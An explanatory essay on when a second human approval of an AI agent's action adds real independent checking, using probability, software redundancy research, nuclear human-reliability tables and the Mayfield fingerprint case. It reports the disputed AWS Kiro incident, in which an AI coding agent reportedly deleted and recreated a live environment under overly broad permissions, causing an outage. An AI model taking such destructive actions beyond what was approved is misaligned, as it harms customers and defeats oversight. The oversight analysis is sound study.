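# When a Second Human Approval of an AI Action Is Independent of the First

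## What is a second approval for, and when is one required for an AI action?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by acting on other computer systems. It can send a payment, delete a database or change a website's code. In some organisations, an agent can only propose its riskier actions, and the software that would carry them out waits until a person approves. If a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo, an organisation may require approval from two people, which is called a four-eyes rule. Banks have long used a form of this rule called maker-checker, in which one employee enters a transaction and another verifies it before the money moves.

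A second approval is meant to catch what the first person overlooked. But if the second person reads the same misleading screen, or simply trusts the colleague who has already agreed, the second approval isn't a separate judgment. How much it adds depends on how independent it is of the first. The two approvals are statistically independent if the second person is no more likely to approve a harmful action when the first has mistakenly approved it.

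### One action from proposal to execution

Suppose an online retailer asks an agent to reduce its storage bill. The agent searches the company's systems, finds a large database that no program has read for ninety days, and proposes to delete it. The company requires two approvals for any deletion, so the agent's command goes into a queue instead of running.

An approver is a person whose agreement the company requires before the action goes ahead. The first approver here is the engineer who gave the agent its task. Her screen shows the agent's two-line summary, the exact command, the name of the database and the estimated saving. She can approve, refuse or ask the agent for more detail. She can also leave the screen to look at what the database holds or ask people who owns it, which might take her 15 minutes. The summary looks sound, and she approves.

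The request then goes to a colleague on her team, the second approver. He sees everything she saw, plus a green tick beside her name, and has the same options she had. If he refuses, the command never runs. If he approves, the software checks that the two approvals came from different accounts and only then runs the command on the database, using credentials that neither approver nor the agent could have used alone.

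The screen does not show that the finance team reads the database once a year to prepare the company's tax return. Deleting it is therefore a bad action, meaning one that a fully informed, careful reviewer would refuse. Approving a bad action is a miss. Both approvers missed for the same reason. They looked only at the ninety days without activity, which are poor evidence about a database that people use once a year.

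The opposite mistake is a false block, the refusal of an action that should have gone ahead. If the database had been dead and the colleague had refused out of general caution, the company would have kept paying to store it. False blocks matter because an approver can avoid every miss by refusing everything, which would make the agent useless.

In some schemes, the two approvers may decide at the same time, without knowing each other's answer. Others may count the person who launched the agent as the first approver, treating the launch as a kind of agreement, in which case only one person may ever examine the action itself. The same problem arises in a bank's maker-checker process when an agent takes over the maker's job, because only one person then judges the payment.

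### Catching mistakes and stopping people from acting alone

Organisations want a second person for two reasons that are easy to confuse. The first is that people make honest mistakes, as the retailer's engineer did. The second is that one person with enough access could steal, sabotage or leak, and requiring two people makes this harder.

Security standards mostly address dishonesty. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, a copy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of security controls, describes the separation of duties as a way to reduce malevolent activity "without collusion". The Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties*, a guideline for that state's agencies, justifies the practice on the grounds that two or more authorised people are much less likely to conspire than one person is to misbehave alone.

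To catch an honest mistake, the second approver has to judge the action separately from the first. The retailer could give its two approvers different hardware keys, put them under different managers and make sure that neither had any financial tie to the other. The tax records would still be gone, because both approvers meant well and believed the summary. A second person who opened the database, or who happened to know how the finance team works, would have helped. Two founders who share every interest in their company can still be very good at checking each other's arithmetic.

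To stop a lone wrongdoer, the two approvers must have separate credentials and separate interests. Someone who holds both passwords can approve twice. A colleague who expects a share of the proceeds, or who depends on the wrongdoer for a promotion, may approve the request anyway. The second approver's careful judgment matters less here, as long as the wrongdoer can't disguise what he is doing. An engineer who wants to copy the customer list to a private account would need someone to approve exactly that, and even a rather inattentive colleague would probably refuse.

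Often, though, a thief can disguise a theft as a routine payment to a supplier. The second approver then sees a bad action with a misleading description, as the retailer's second approver did. Preventing fraud therefore requires some separate judgment as well as separate passwords. But separate passwords and other access controls do little to catch honest mistakes. At Citibank in 2020, three people approved a payment of roughly $900 million by mistake.

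The party acting alone may also be an AI agent. If the agent works under an engineer's account, software that identifies people by account will treat the engineer and the agent as one actor.

### The Kiro incident at Amazon Web Services

By one account, such an arrangement was in place when part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, went down in December 2025. The Financial Times first reported the story late on 19 February 2026 and Amazon disputed it the next day, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*.

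The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account, which came from four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December, engineers allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the computing resources and settings on which a service runs. A customer-facing system was then interrupted for 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the people operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval before making changes, although AWS would normally have required it. The newspaper also reported a similar incident involving Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

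Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", and denied that AI was the cause. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had been using a role "with broader permissions than expected". In cloud computing, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job. Amazon said the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 geographic regions. It also said that no customer had contacted it about the interruption, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a command typed by hand. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". TechTarget observed that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

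These accounts disagree much more about blame than about approvals. A role with excessive permissions could plausibly have removed a normal approval requirement. Among other safeguards, Amazon later added "mandatory peer review for production access", production being the live systems that customers depend on. This suggests that, before December, somebody at AWS could reach at least some of those systems without a colleague's agreement. Peer review is as sensible a response to a careless engineer as to a wayward agent, so The Decoder seems too quick to find this remedy hard to reconcile with user error.

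Amazon also pointed out that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it takes any action. But that request goes to the person using Kiro, so it obtains only a first approval.

It's much less clear that a second approver would have prevented the outage. A colleague who saw a request to rebuild a faulty environment behind a cost-reporting tool might well have approved it without close scrutiny. The outcome would depend largely on who that colleague was and what they looked at. The Stack noted that Amazon had not specified who counts as a "peer", or whether the new rule covers an agent's access to production as well as a person's.

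A similar dispute followed in March 2026, this time about Amazon's retail website. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, relayed a Financial Times report that Amazon would require more senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denied introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who work with AI tools. It said that only one of the recent retail outages had involved such a tool, and that in that case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Senior sign-off might not have caught the error, because a senior engineer who checked the advice against the same wiki could easily have found support for it.

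### What the rules require

For most agent actions, the organisation running the agent decides how many people must approve, and many actions don't get even one careful check. In a SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers, cited by TechTarget, 96% did not trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, but only 48% always checked it before committing it (saving it to a project's shared history).

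The European Union's AI Act contains a narrow two-person rule for remote biometric identification. Article 14(5) bars an organisation using such a system from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page carries the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026.

The European Commission's *Recital 17* defines remote biometric identification as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. This would include a camera that compares shoppers' faces with a list of known shoplifters, but not an airport gate that confirms that a traveller is the person in the passport. An agent that pays invoices or deletes databases is clearly outside the definition. Other high-risk AI systems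 come under the rest of Article 14, which sets no minimum number of overseers. It requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand, override and stop it, and to stay alert to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without the scrutiny the evidence calls for.

The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. This could exempt many of the cases in which a wrong match does the most damage, such as when it leads to an arrest, though that depends on what national legislatures decide.

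The rule also does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the requirements for this class of system to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market or in service by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

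The Act does not define "separately", the important word in paragraph 5. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, one of the explanatory passages that precede the law's articles, gives some guidance. The two people may belong to the same organisation, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The checks should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically. This leaves open whether the second person may see the first person's answer, and whether both may rely on the same pair of photographs and the same similarity score. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35* does mention independence, in the context of police use of real-time identification in public places, which needs authorisation from a court or "an independent administrative authority". But an official who is institutionally independent of the police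 can still believe a misleading match.

The American standard covers a wider range of actions but requires less. NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, includes a control called dual authorization, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*. An organisation that adopts it must enforce approval by two authorised individuals for "privileged commands" (those that ordinary users can't run) or for other actions. The organisation chooses which commands and actions to list, so it could include an agent's deletions or leave them out. A related control, in Tenable's *Dual Authorization*, covers moving or deleting audit records, which a dishonest insider would want to erase first. The guidance accompanying AC-3(2) describes the control as protection against insider threats. It advises organisations to consider rotating the duty so that pairs of approvers don't collude, and to weigh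 the risks of requiring two approvals where public safety needs an immediate response.

NIST uses "authorized" to mean having permission. The control doesn't specify what the second person must examine or whether the first verdict should be hidden from them. Rotating approvers might incidentally improve judgment, since different people miss different things, but it wouldn't fix a bad summary that every pair reads.

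This vagueness carries over into enforcement. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives examples of what an auditor's checklist might include, such as whether the overseer knows that people tend to overtrust AI outputs and whether there is a stop button. It notes that such lists are easy to apply but may fall short of the Act's larger aim of reducing risk. An auditor checking a two-person rule would naturally look for a log with two names in it, and the retailer that deleted its own tax records would pass that check.

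## What does independence mean, and how much is it worth?

A log with two names shows that two people approved an action. How much safety the second approval adds depends on how often each approver makes a mistake and how often both make one on the same action. We can work this out with basic probability, mostly through one invented example.

### Two approvers and 10,000 actions

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions in a year, of which 100 are bad. Each approver misses 20% of the bad actions and blocks 5% of the good ones. A single approver would therefore let 20 bad actions through and block 495 of the 9,900 good ones.

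The company now adds a second approver with the same error rates, and an action needs both approvals. If their errors are independent, the second approver misses 20% of the 20 bad actions the first let through, so 4 go ahead. This kind of independence is called conditional independence, which means that the chance of one approver missing a bad action is the same whether or not the other missed it. The same condition applies separately to false blocks among good actions.

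The word "conditional" matters because the verdicts of two competent approvers will always be related, since both respond to whether the action is bad. In the example, each approver would refuse 5.75% of all actions. An action that one has refused is more likely to be bad, so the chance that the other would refuse it too is about 15%, even with independent errors. Frequent agreement is therefore no sign that one approver is copying the other, since these two would agree on about 90% of actions even if their errors were independent.

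Error correlation, written r, measures how far the errors coincide. It is 0 under independence and 1 when two equally accurate approvers always err together. If each approver misses a share p of the bad actions, the joint miss rate (the share of bad actions that both approve) is:

p² + r × p(1 − p)

The p² is the overlap that chance alone would produce. If every miss were shared, the joint miss rate would be p, and p(1 − p) is the gap between the two. The correlation r gives the fraction of that gap that the approvers' errors fill. With p at 20%, the joint miss rate is 4% when r = 0, 12% when r = 0.5 and 20% when r = 1. In the last case the second approver catches nothing that the first missed. (If the approvers miss different shares, p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].)

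Dividing the joint miss rate by p gives the chance that the second approver misses a bad action the first has already missed, which is p + r(1 − p). With p = 0.2 and r = 0.5, this is 60%, so a second approver who catches 80% of bad actions when working alone catches only 40% of those the first missed. In general, a correlation of r reduces the second approver's chance of catching the first's misses by a fraction r, compared with independence.

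Correlation does proportionally more damage when the approvers are good. If each misses only 1% of bad actions, two independent approvers would both miss one in 10,000. At r = 0.5, they would both miss about one in 200, or about fifty times as many. However low their individual miss rate, adding a second approver at r = 0.5 always removes less than half of the misses.

False blocks change in the opposite direction, because either approver can refuse an action. If each falsely blocks a share f of good actions, together they block 2f − [f² + r × f(1 − f)]. The bracketed term is the share that both would block, subtracted so that it isn't counted twice.

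| Arrangement | Bad actions approved, of 100 | Good actions blocked, of 9,900 | Chance that an approved action is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approval | 20 | 495 | 0.21% |
| Two approvals, r = 0 | 4 | 965 | 0.045% |
| Two approvals, r = 0.5 | 12 | 730 | 0.13% |
| Two approvals, r = 1 | 20 | 495 | 0.21% |

The table uses the same r for misses and for false blocks, but the two may differ in practice. For example, an agent's summary that leaves out an inconvenient fact could make both approvers miss the same bad actions without making either of them refuse a good one.

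### Requiring both approvals, or either

In the example, a second independent approver stops 16 more bad actions, but also 470 more good ones. Leaving aside the approver's time, this is worthwhile if a bad action does more than about 29 times as much harm as blocking a good one. Deleting a company's tax records would easily meet that threshold, though a clumsy change to an internal web page probably wouldn't.

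At r = 0.5 the second approver stops 8 more bad actions and 235 more good ones. Both numbers are about half what they would be if his errors were independent of the first approver's, so the ratio is still 29 to 1. But he still has to read all 9,425 requests that the first approved, so he finds one more bad action for every 1,200 or so requests, compared with one for every 600 or so if their errors are independent.

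In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared a hierarchy, where a project goes ahead only if both evaluators approve, with a polyarchy, where approval from either is enough. A polyarchy accepts more of the good projects but also more of the bad ones, so which structure is better depends on how common bad projects are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

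With the retailer's figures and independent errors, letting either person approve an action would let 36 bad actions through and block only 25 good ones. If the errors were correlated at r = 0.5, 28 bad actions would get through and 260 good ones would be blocked. Whether one approval is enough or both are required, correlation moves the results back towards those of a single approver, so it also weakens a scheme meant to save good proposals from one person's excessive caution. A four-eyes rule, which requires both approvals, makes sense when bad actions do much more harm than delays. On these figures, a company that applied it to everything its agent did would refuse nearly a tenth of the agent's good work.

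### What the second verdict adds

Once the first approver has approved an action, the second verdict is informative only to the extent that it changes how likely the action is to be bad. Write B for a bad action, G for a good one, and A₁ and A₂ for the two approvals. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that an action with both approvals is bad:

P(B | A₁, A₂) / P(G | A₁, A₂) = [P(B | A₁) / P(G | A₁)] × [P(A₂ | B, A₁) / P(A₂ | G, A₁)]

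The first bracket holds the odds after one approval, about 1 to 470 in the example. The last bracket, called a likelihood ratio, holds all the evidence the second approval adds. It is the probability that he approves a bad action she has approved, divided by the probability that he approves a good action she has approved. Under independence, her approval changes neither probability, so the ratio is 0.2/0.95, or 0.21, and the odds fall to about 1 to 2,230. At r = 0.5 the ratio is 0.6/0.975, or 0.62, and the odds fall only to 1 to 764. At r = 1 the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

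Correlation makes a second approval less informative, but it doesn't weaken a refusal. Correlation makes it rarer for him to refuse something she approved, but when he does, the odds that it is bad rise sixteenfold, whether r is 0 or 0.5 (again assuming the same r for both kinds of error). This seems a good reason for a company to take a lone refusal seriously, even when it suspects that its approvers mostly think alike.

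Information theory has a single expression for what the second verdict adds on average, the conditional mutual information:

I(X; V₂ | V₁) = H(X | V₁) − H(X | V₁, V₂)

Here X is whether the action is bad, V₁ and V₂ are the verdicts, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The expression equals zero exactly when the second verdict never changes the probability that the action is bad. In the example, after a first approval, a second verdict removes about 26% of the remaining uncertainty if it is independent and about 11% if r = 0.5.

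A second approver has to be able to tell bad actions from good ones, as well as avoid repeating the first approver's mistakes. Someone who approves by tossing a coin makes errors that are independent of the first approver's, but he would stop 10 of the 20 bad actions that reached him and about 4,700 good ones. Because his likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.5, the actions he approved would be bad as often as the ones that reached him.

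### Why people who never confer still err together

An obvious way to get independent errors is to keep the two approvers apart. Software engineers tried something very similar to protect aircraft and nuclear reactors from programming mistakes. They had separate teams write programs to the same specification, and ran the programs side by side. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) recount in *Modelling software design diversity* that early practitioners took independence to mean mainly that the teams did not communicate. Many then assumed that the programs would fail independently too.

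In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Littlewood and colleagues describe, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and the experimenters ran each on a million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had by then worked out why this should happen even to teams that never exchange a word. Their argument carries over to approvers with little change. Imagine a large pool of people who could do the job, and let θ(x) be the share of them who would miss a particular bad action x. Call this the action's difficulty. If the company draws two people at random and they don't confer, the chance that both miss x is θ(x)². On any given action, then, they err independently. But the joint miss rate is an average over all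 the bad actions, easy and hard:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E stands for the average over bad actions, and Var for the variance, which measures how much their difficulty differs. The first term on the right is the p² that independence predicts. The variance can't be negative, so the probability that both approvers err is greater than p² unless every bad action is equally hard.

Suppose half of bad actions are easy to catch and each approver misses 2% of them, while the other half are hard and each approver misses 38%. The average miss rate is still 20%. But the joint miss rate is the average of 0.02² and 0.38², or 7.24%, so about 7 in every 100 bad actions get through, instead of the 4 that would if the misses were independent. That is an r of about 0.2 between two people who have never met. If the first approver misses an action, it has a 95% chance of being a hard one, so the second approver's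 chance of missing it is 36%.

Almost anyone would refuse to delete a database that the checkout system writes to every second. The retailer's tax database was probably a hard case, and putting the two approvers in separate buildings would not have helped.

Eckhardt and Lee gave a smaller example with coins. Two coins each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and someone picks the condition at random. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both do so 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent. The difference is small because the two conditions are so similar, but it can be much larger. Littlewood and colleagues constructed a case in which 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, while the rest cause between 10% and 70% of programs to fail. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs, and a pair fails together on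 0.37%. If the failures were independent, the pair would fail together on only 0.0034% of inputs, about a hundredth as often.

So a low error rate is no evidence of independence, which depends on how evenly errors are spread across inputs. Eckhardt and Lee thought it unlikely that all inputs would be equally difficult in most applications. It seems no likelier for an agent's proposals, which might range from obvious blunders to mistakes that only one person in the company could recognise.

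A second version, or a second approver, can still help. Knight and Leveson's programs, combined in threes with a majority vote, were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. In another experiment that Littlewood and colleagues cite, a second version masked about 70% of the first's failures. But some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs. A company can't assume that the pair it has appointed will match an average over many possible pairs, so it needs to estimate r from its own records.

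Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation number could capture how errors coincide. The half-easy, half-hard example supports their doubt. Suppose the agent improves and stops proposing the easy bad actions, leaving only those that each approver misses 38% of the time. Difficulty no longer varies, so r falls from 0.2 to 0, but the joint miss rate among the remaining bad actions is 14.4%, twice what it was. Because r depends on the mix of actions as well as the pair of approvers, a fall in r is an improvement only if the joint miss rate also falls.

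### A second approver with different strengths

If shared difficulty is the trouble, it should help to pick a second approver who finds different things difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the earlier model to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the joint failure rate becomes:

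E[θ₁θ₂] = E[θ₁] × E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance on the right measures whether the same cases are hard for both approvers. Unlike a variance, it can be negative. Suppose the first approver misses 2% of one half of the bad actions and 38% of the other half, and the second approver has the opposite pattern. Each misses 20% overall, but for every bad action, one of the two almost never misses it. The joint miss rate is 0.02 × 0.38, or 0.76%, which is less than a fifth of the 4% that independence would give. At the retailer, an engineer who can read a deletion command and an accountant who knows which records the company must keep might come close to this.

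It would be rash to count on negative correlation. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation for Knight and Leveson's programs. They found a negative one in data from another experiment, in which the researchers had planted the errors, but Littlewood and colleagues regard that case as rather contrived and saw no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application.

If two approvers are equally good on average, any difference in what they find hard makes them less likely to both miss a problem than two people who find the same things hard. This is true even if the things they find hard are positively correlated. Littlewood and colleagues similarly think it is justified to have people with different expertise review a project's requirements.

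The condition that the two approvers be equally good matters. Suppose the first approver, who misses 2% of the bad actions she finds easy and 38% of those she finds hard, is paired with someone who misses 90% of the first group and 36% of the second. Their errors are negatively correlated, but they jointly miss 7.74% of bad actions, slightly more than the 7.24% that she and a colleague just like her would miss. He is too weak overall, and he is barely better than she is on the actions where she needs help. A company that chose a second approver only for a different perspective could easily make this mistake.

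### Grading the dependence between two people

Nuclear engineers have estimated the reliability of human checking for decades, usually without good data. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, considered one plant worker checking another's work. If the two were equally error-prone and fully independent, the chance of an uncaught error would be the square of one worker's error rate. They called this "most unusual". They thought the other extreme, in which the checker never catches an error, was less unusual but still unlikely for two people.

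Between these extremes they placed three intermediate levels. Each level comes with a formula for the chance that the second task fails once the first has failed, where k is the second task's failure rate on its own. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, set out the five formulas and showed that they all have the form a + (1 − a)k. That is the same as p + r(1 − p), with a in the place of r. Applied to approvers who each miss 20% of bad actions, the levels give these results:

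| Level of dependence | Formula | Chance the second approver misses what the first missed | Bad actions both approve, of 100 | Equivalent r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 20% | 4 | 0 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 24% | 4.8 | 0.05 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 31% | 6.3 | 0.14 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 60% | 12 | 0.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20 | 1 |

The r of 0.5 in the 10,000-action example is what the handbook calls high dependence. Case difficulty alone produced an r of 0.2, which is between moderate and high dependence, even if neither approver sees the other's name.

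Swain and Guttmann let the analyst judge which level applies, with some guidance. Dependence is greater when two tasks are closer in time and space, and when two workers are more alike in status, training and responsibility. They advised an analyst who can't decide between two levels to use the higher. They knew that dependence could be negative, for instance between rivals, but thought this rare in a plant where people generally cooperate, and left it out of the model.

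One of their illustrations is a man checking his own tax return. If he adds up a column of figures again in the same direction, they assign high dependence, because he is likely to repeat his slip. If he adds from the bottom up, dependence is low but not zero, since a badly written 3 may look like an 8 both times. If he waits a day and starts afresh, his arithmetic is effectively independent of the day before. But if he misunderstood an ambiguous instruction on the form, he will probably misunderstand it again even after a day, so they put the dependence at high or complete. If he gives a tax firm a false but believable record of his expenses, the firm's check is completely dependent on him, however good its accountants are.

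The numbers assigned to the levels deserve less trust than the reasoning. Swain and Guttmann said that much of the handbook rested on their own judgment, and they hoped others would test it. According to Yang and Park, analysts have used the formulas unchanged for more than forty years, although the values had no documented technical basis.

Yang and Park tried to supply one, using errors that student operators made while starting up a simulated reactor. Their estimates of a for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%. This is weak evidence, because each estimate rests on only one or two occasions when both actions failed, and the same person performed both actions in a pair, rather than a worker and a checker. They also assumed that each action would fail 0.1% of the time on its own, because the observed failure rates might already include some dependence. One of these actions failed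 in a third of the trials. If that rate is the baseline, the estimate for one of its pairs drops from 53% to about 30%. The five levels are best used to state a guess about how dependent two human approvers are.

### How many independent judges is that?

Statisticians have another way to express the loss. If n judges have errors with correlation r between every pair, together they are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

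independent judges. For two approvers this is 2/(1 + r), so a pair with r = 0.5 is worth 1.33 judges. The formula comes from averaging. When n people each estimate a quantity and their errors are independent, the variance of their average is 1/n of one person's variance. When the errors are correlated, it is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, and dividing n by this factor gives the number of independent people whose average would be just as precise.

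Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied how to combine estimates whose errors are related, particularly when those errors are normally distributed. They showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each further source can fall very quickly. If r is the correlation between judges' errors, the equivalent number of independent judges approaches 1/r as judges are added, but never exceeds it. At r = 0.5, a thousand judges are worth less than two independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives this ceiling for panels of AI judges and states its assumption that the errors of every pair are equally correlated.

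Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven developers. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same accuracy.

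Case difficulty seems to explain little of the panel's shortfall. Disagreement among the human annotators, which Kohli used to measure difficulty, accounted for only about 7% of it. But this measures what people find hard, and the models may share difficulties that people don't have. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a unanimous panel looks the same from outside whether everyone is right or everyone is wrong. This applies to human approvers too.

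The equivalent number is a useful summary for averages and majority votes, but a four-eyes rule gives each person a veto. At r = 0.5, the difference matters little for approvers who each miss 20% of bad actions, because 1.33 independent judges would jointly miss 0.2 to the power of 1.33, or 11.7%, close to the true 12%. For approvers who each miss 1%, the same calculation gives 0.22%, while the true joint miss rate is 0.505%. A company with careful approvers would therefore underestimate its joint misses by more than half if it used the equivalent number. It should use the joint miss formula for two people and keep the equivalent number for comparing larger panels.

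Because r describes only pairs of approvers, it does not by itself determine the joint miss rate of a larger panel. In the half-easy, half-hard example, a third approver from the same pool would cut the joint miss rate from 7.24% to 2.74%, compared with 0.8% under full independence. Another pool with the same r between every pair could have a different miss rate for three approvers. If the three approvers' false blocks were independent, together they would block about 1,400 of the 9,900 good actions.

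## What happens when the second person knows the first person's answer?

The joint miss rates calculated so far apply to approvers who never confer. But the retailer's second approver saw a green tick beside his colleague's name before he read the request. Seeing the first person's verdict can lead the second to repeat the same mistake, even on cases that would not otherwise be hard.

One effect is anchoring, the tendency to start from a given answer and move too little away from it. If the second approver had reviewed the deletion without knowing the first approver's answer, he might have put the chance of trouble at one in ten. Starting from "she thinks it's fine", he might raise his estimate only to one in fifty. Her approval also affects what he looks for. To work out what could be wrong with the request, he has to think about who might need the database, but if he asks why she approved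 it, he finds the ninety days without activity and can stop there. Once she has approved, he can agree without saying anything, but to refuse he has to explain himself to her, and a vague worry about annual records may not seem like enough.

### The Mayfield fingerprint

Investigators later examined one such case in detail. On 11 March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid, killing about 200 people. The Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked for help through Interpol. An FBI computer search of millions of prints produced 20 candidates. An examiner named Green went through them and matched the print to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner, John Massey, verified the match, and a unit chief, Michael Wieners, agreed with it. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May, and he spent two weeks in custody. On 19 May Kenneth Moses, an expert appointed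 by the court, also agreed with the match. But the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian whom the Spanish police identified, and the FBI withdrew its identification of Mayfield on 24 May.

The Office of the Inspector General, the US Justice Department's internal watchdog, interviewed about 70 people for its *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, which gives the unusual similarity of the two men's prints as a major cause. Ten of the ridge endings and splits that matched Mayfield's print also matched Daoud's. Daoud's prints were not in the FBI's database, and when the right print is missing, a search for the closest match returns the wrong print most likely to confuse an examiner. One fingerprint expert told the investigators that he had come across 25 to 30 mistaken identifications in 14 years on a certification board, all but one involving a computer search.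 Several experts might therefore have got this hard case wrong without influencing one another.

The similarity between Mayfield's and Daoud's prints doesn't fully explain the misidentification. Green also charted five features that Daoud's finger did not have. The print from Madrid gave little or no support for them, and he seems to have read them into it after seeing Mayfield's. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General calls this circular reasoning. The upper left part of the Madrid print did not match Mayfield's at all, so the examiners attributed it to a separate touch, possibly by another person. Each of their explanations for the differences was plausible on its own, but they relied on too many.

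Green got his starting answer from the candidate print itself, not from a colleague or from anything he knew about Mayfield. He told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that he knew only an identification number and that the print came from a left index finger. A verifier who hears that a colleague has already found a match also starts with an answer, and may search in the same way.

The FBI told its verifiers the first examiner's conclusion. Some members of an international panel of fingerprint experts thought this had "tainted" the later examinations. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General did not find enough evidence to conclude that it had tainted Massey's, since he declined to be interviewed and had left no record of his reasoning. He had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints instead of relying on a screen image. He was also a retired examiner working on contract, so he did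 not depend on Green for assignments or promotion. Wieners, by contrast, admitted that knowing his colleagues' conclusions had biased him because he thought so highly of their skills. He reviewed their results without doing a complete examination of his own, and no policy required him to do one.

The investigators gave some weight to the court's expert, Moses, who reached the same conclusion although he had no FBI colleagues to please. His agreement is good evidence that the error didn't require workplace pressure, but much weaker evidence against anchoring, because the court had appointed him to review the FBI's identification and he knew what it was. He later said that after he found eight matching points, his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". Massey and Wieners also knew Green's answer before they gave their own.

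The Spanish police also knew the FBI's verdict, and Green had prepared charts for them showing 15 points of similarity, but they still reported a negative result on 13 April. Knowing a verdict doesn't compel people to agree with it. Two days later the FBI examiners repeated that they were "absolutely confident", without having asked what the Spanish doubts were based on. A lone refusal is strong evidence that something is wrong, but the FBI did not have a fresh examiner look at the prints. By this time the laboratory also knew that Mayfield was a Muslim who had represented a convicted terrorist, and the investigators thought this knowledge had probably contributed to its reluctance to reconsider.

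Wieners had never had to settle a dispute between an examiner and a verifier since becoming unit chief in 2001, although his unit had completed thousands of identifications. Such a dispute went to a supervisor, who might have to decide that one of the two had made a mistake, so refusing to verify a match meant accusing a colleague of error. Prints from crime scenes are often smudged or incomplete, so two careful people would probably differ on at least a few out of thousands, even if the first examiners took extra care because they knew that someone would check their work.

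The DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended blind verification, in which the verifier doesn't know the earlier conclusion. By the time of the Office's *A Review of the FBI’s Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), the FBI had also begun requiring the first examiner to finish and record the analysis of a crime-scene print before looking at any known prints.

### When it makes sense to defer

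It was reasonable for Wieners to trust two skilled colleagues. Someone who knows less than a colleague, or has looked less closely, will often make fewer mistakes by following that colleague's judgment. But following the first approver can make the second more accurate and still reduce the number of mistakes the pair catches.

Suppose the retailer's first approver misses 20% of bad actions and blocks 5% of good ones, as before, but the second misses 40% and blocks 10%. Over 10,000 actions, 100 of them bad, the first would give 515 wrong verdicts and the second 1,030. If the second always copied the first, he would halve his errors, but the pair would approve 20 bad actions instead of the 8 they would approve if they erred independently. Copying would also reduce false blocks by about 940, but the company would get the same reduction by removing the second approval.

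Copying is a crude way to defer. A more careful second approver would treat the first approver's approval as one piece of evidence and weigh it against his own findings. Suppose the two approvers are equally good, and he finds something that would make him refuse if he were working alone. That finding multiplies the odds that the action is bad by 16. If he doesn't know her answer, the odds rise from 1:99 to about 1:6. If he knows she approved, they start at 1:470 and rise only to about 1:29. If a bad action does 20 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a good one, he should refuse when he doesn't know her answer and approve when he knows she approved.

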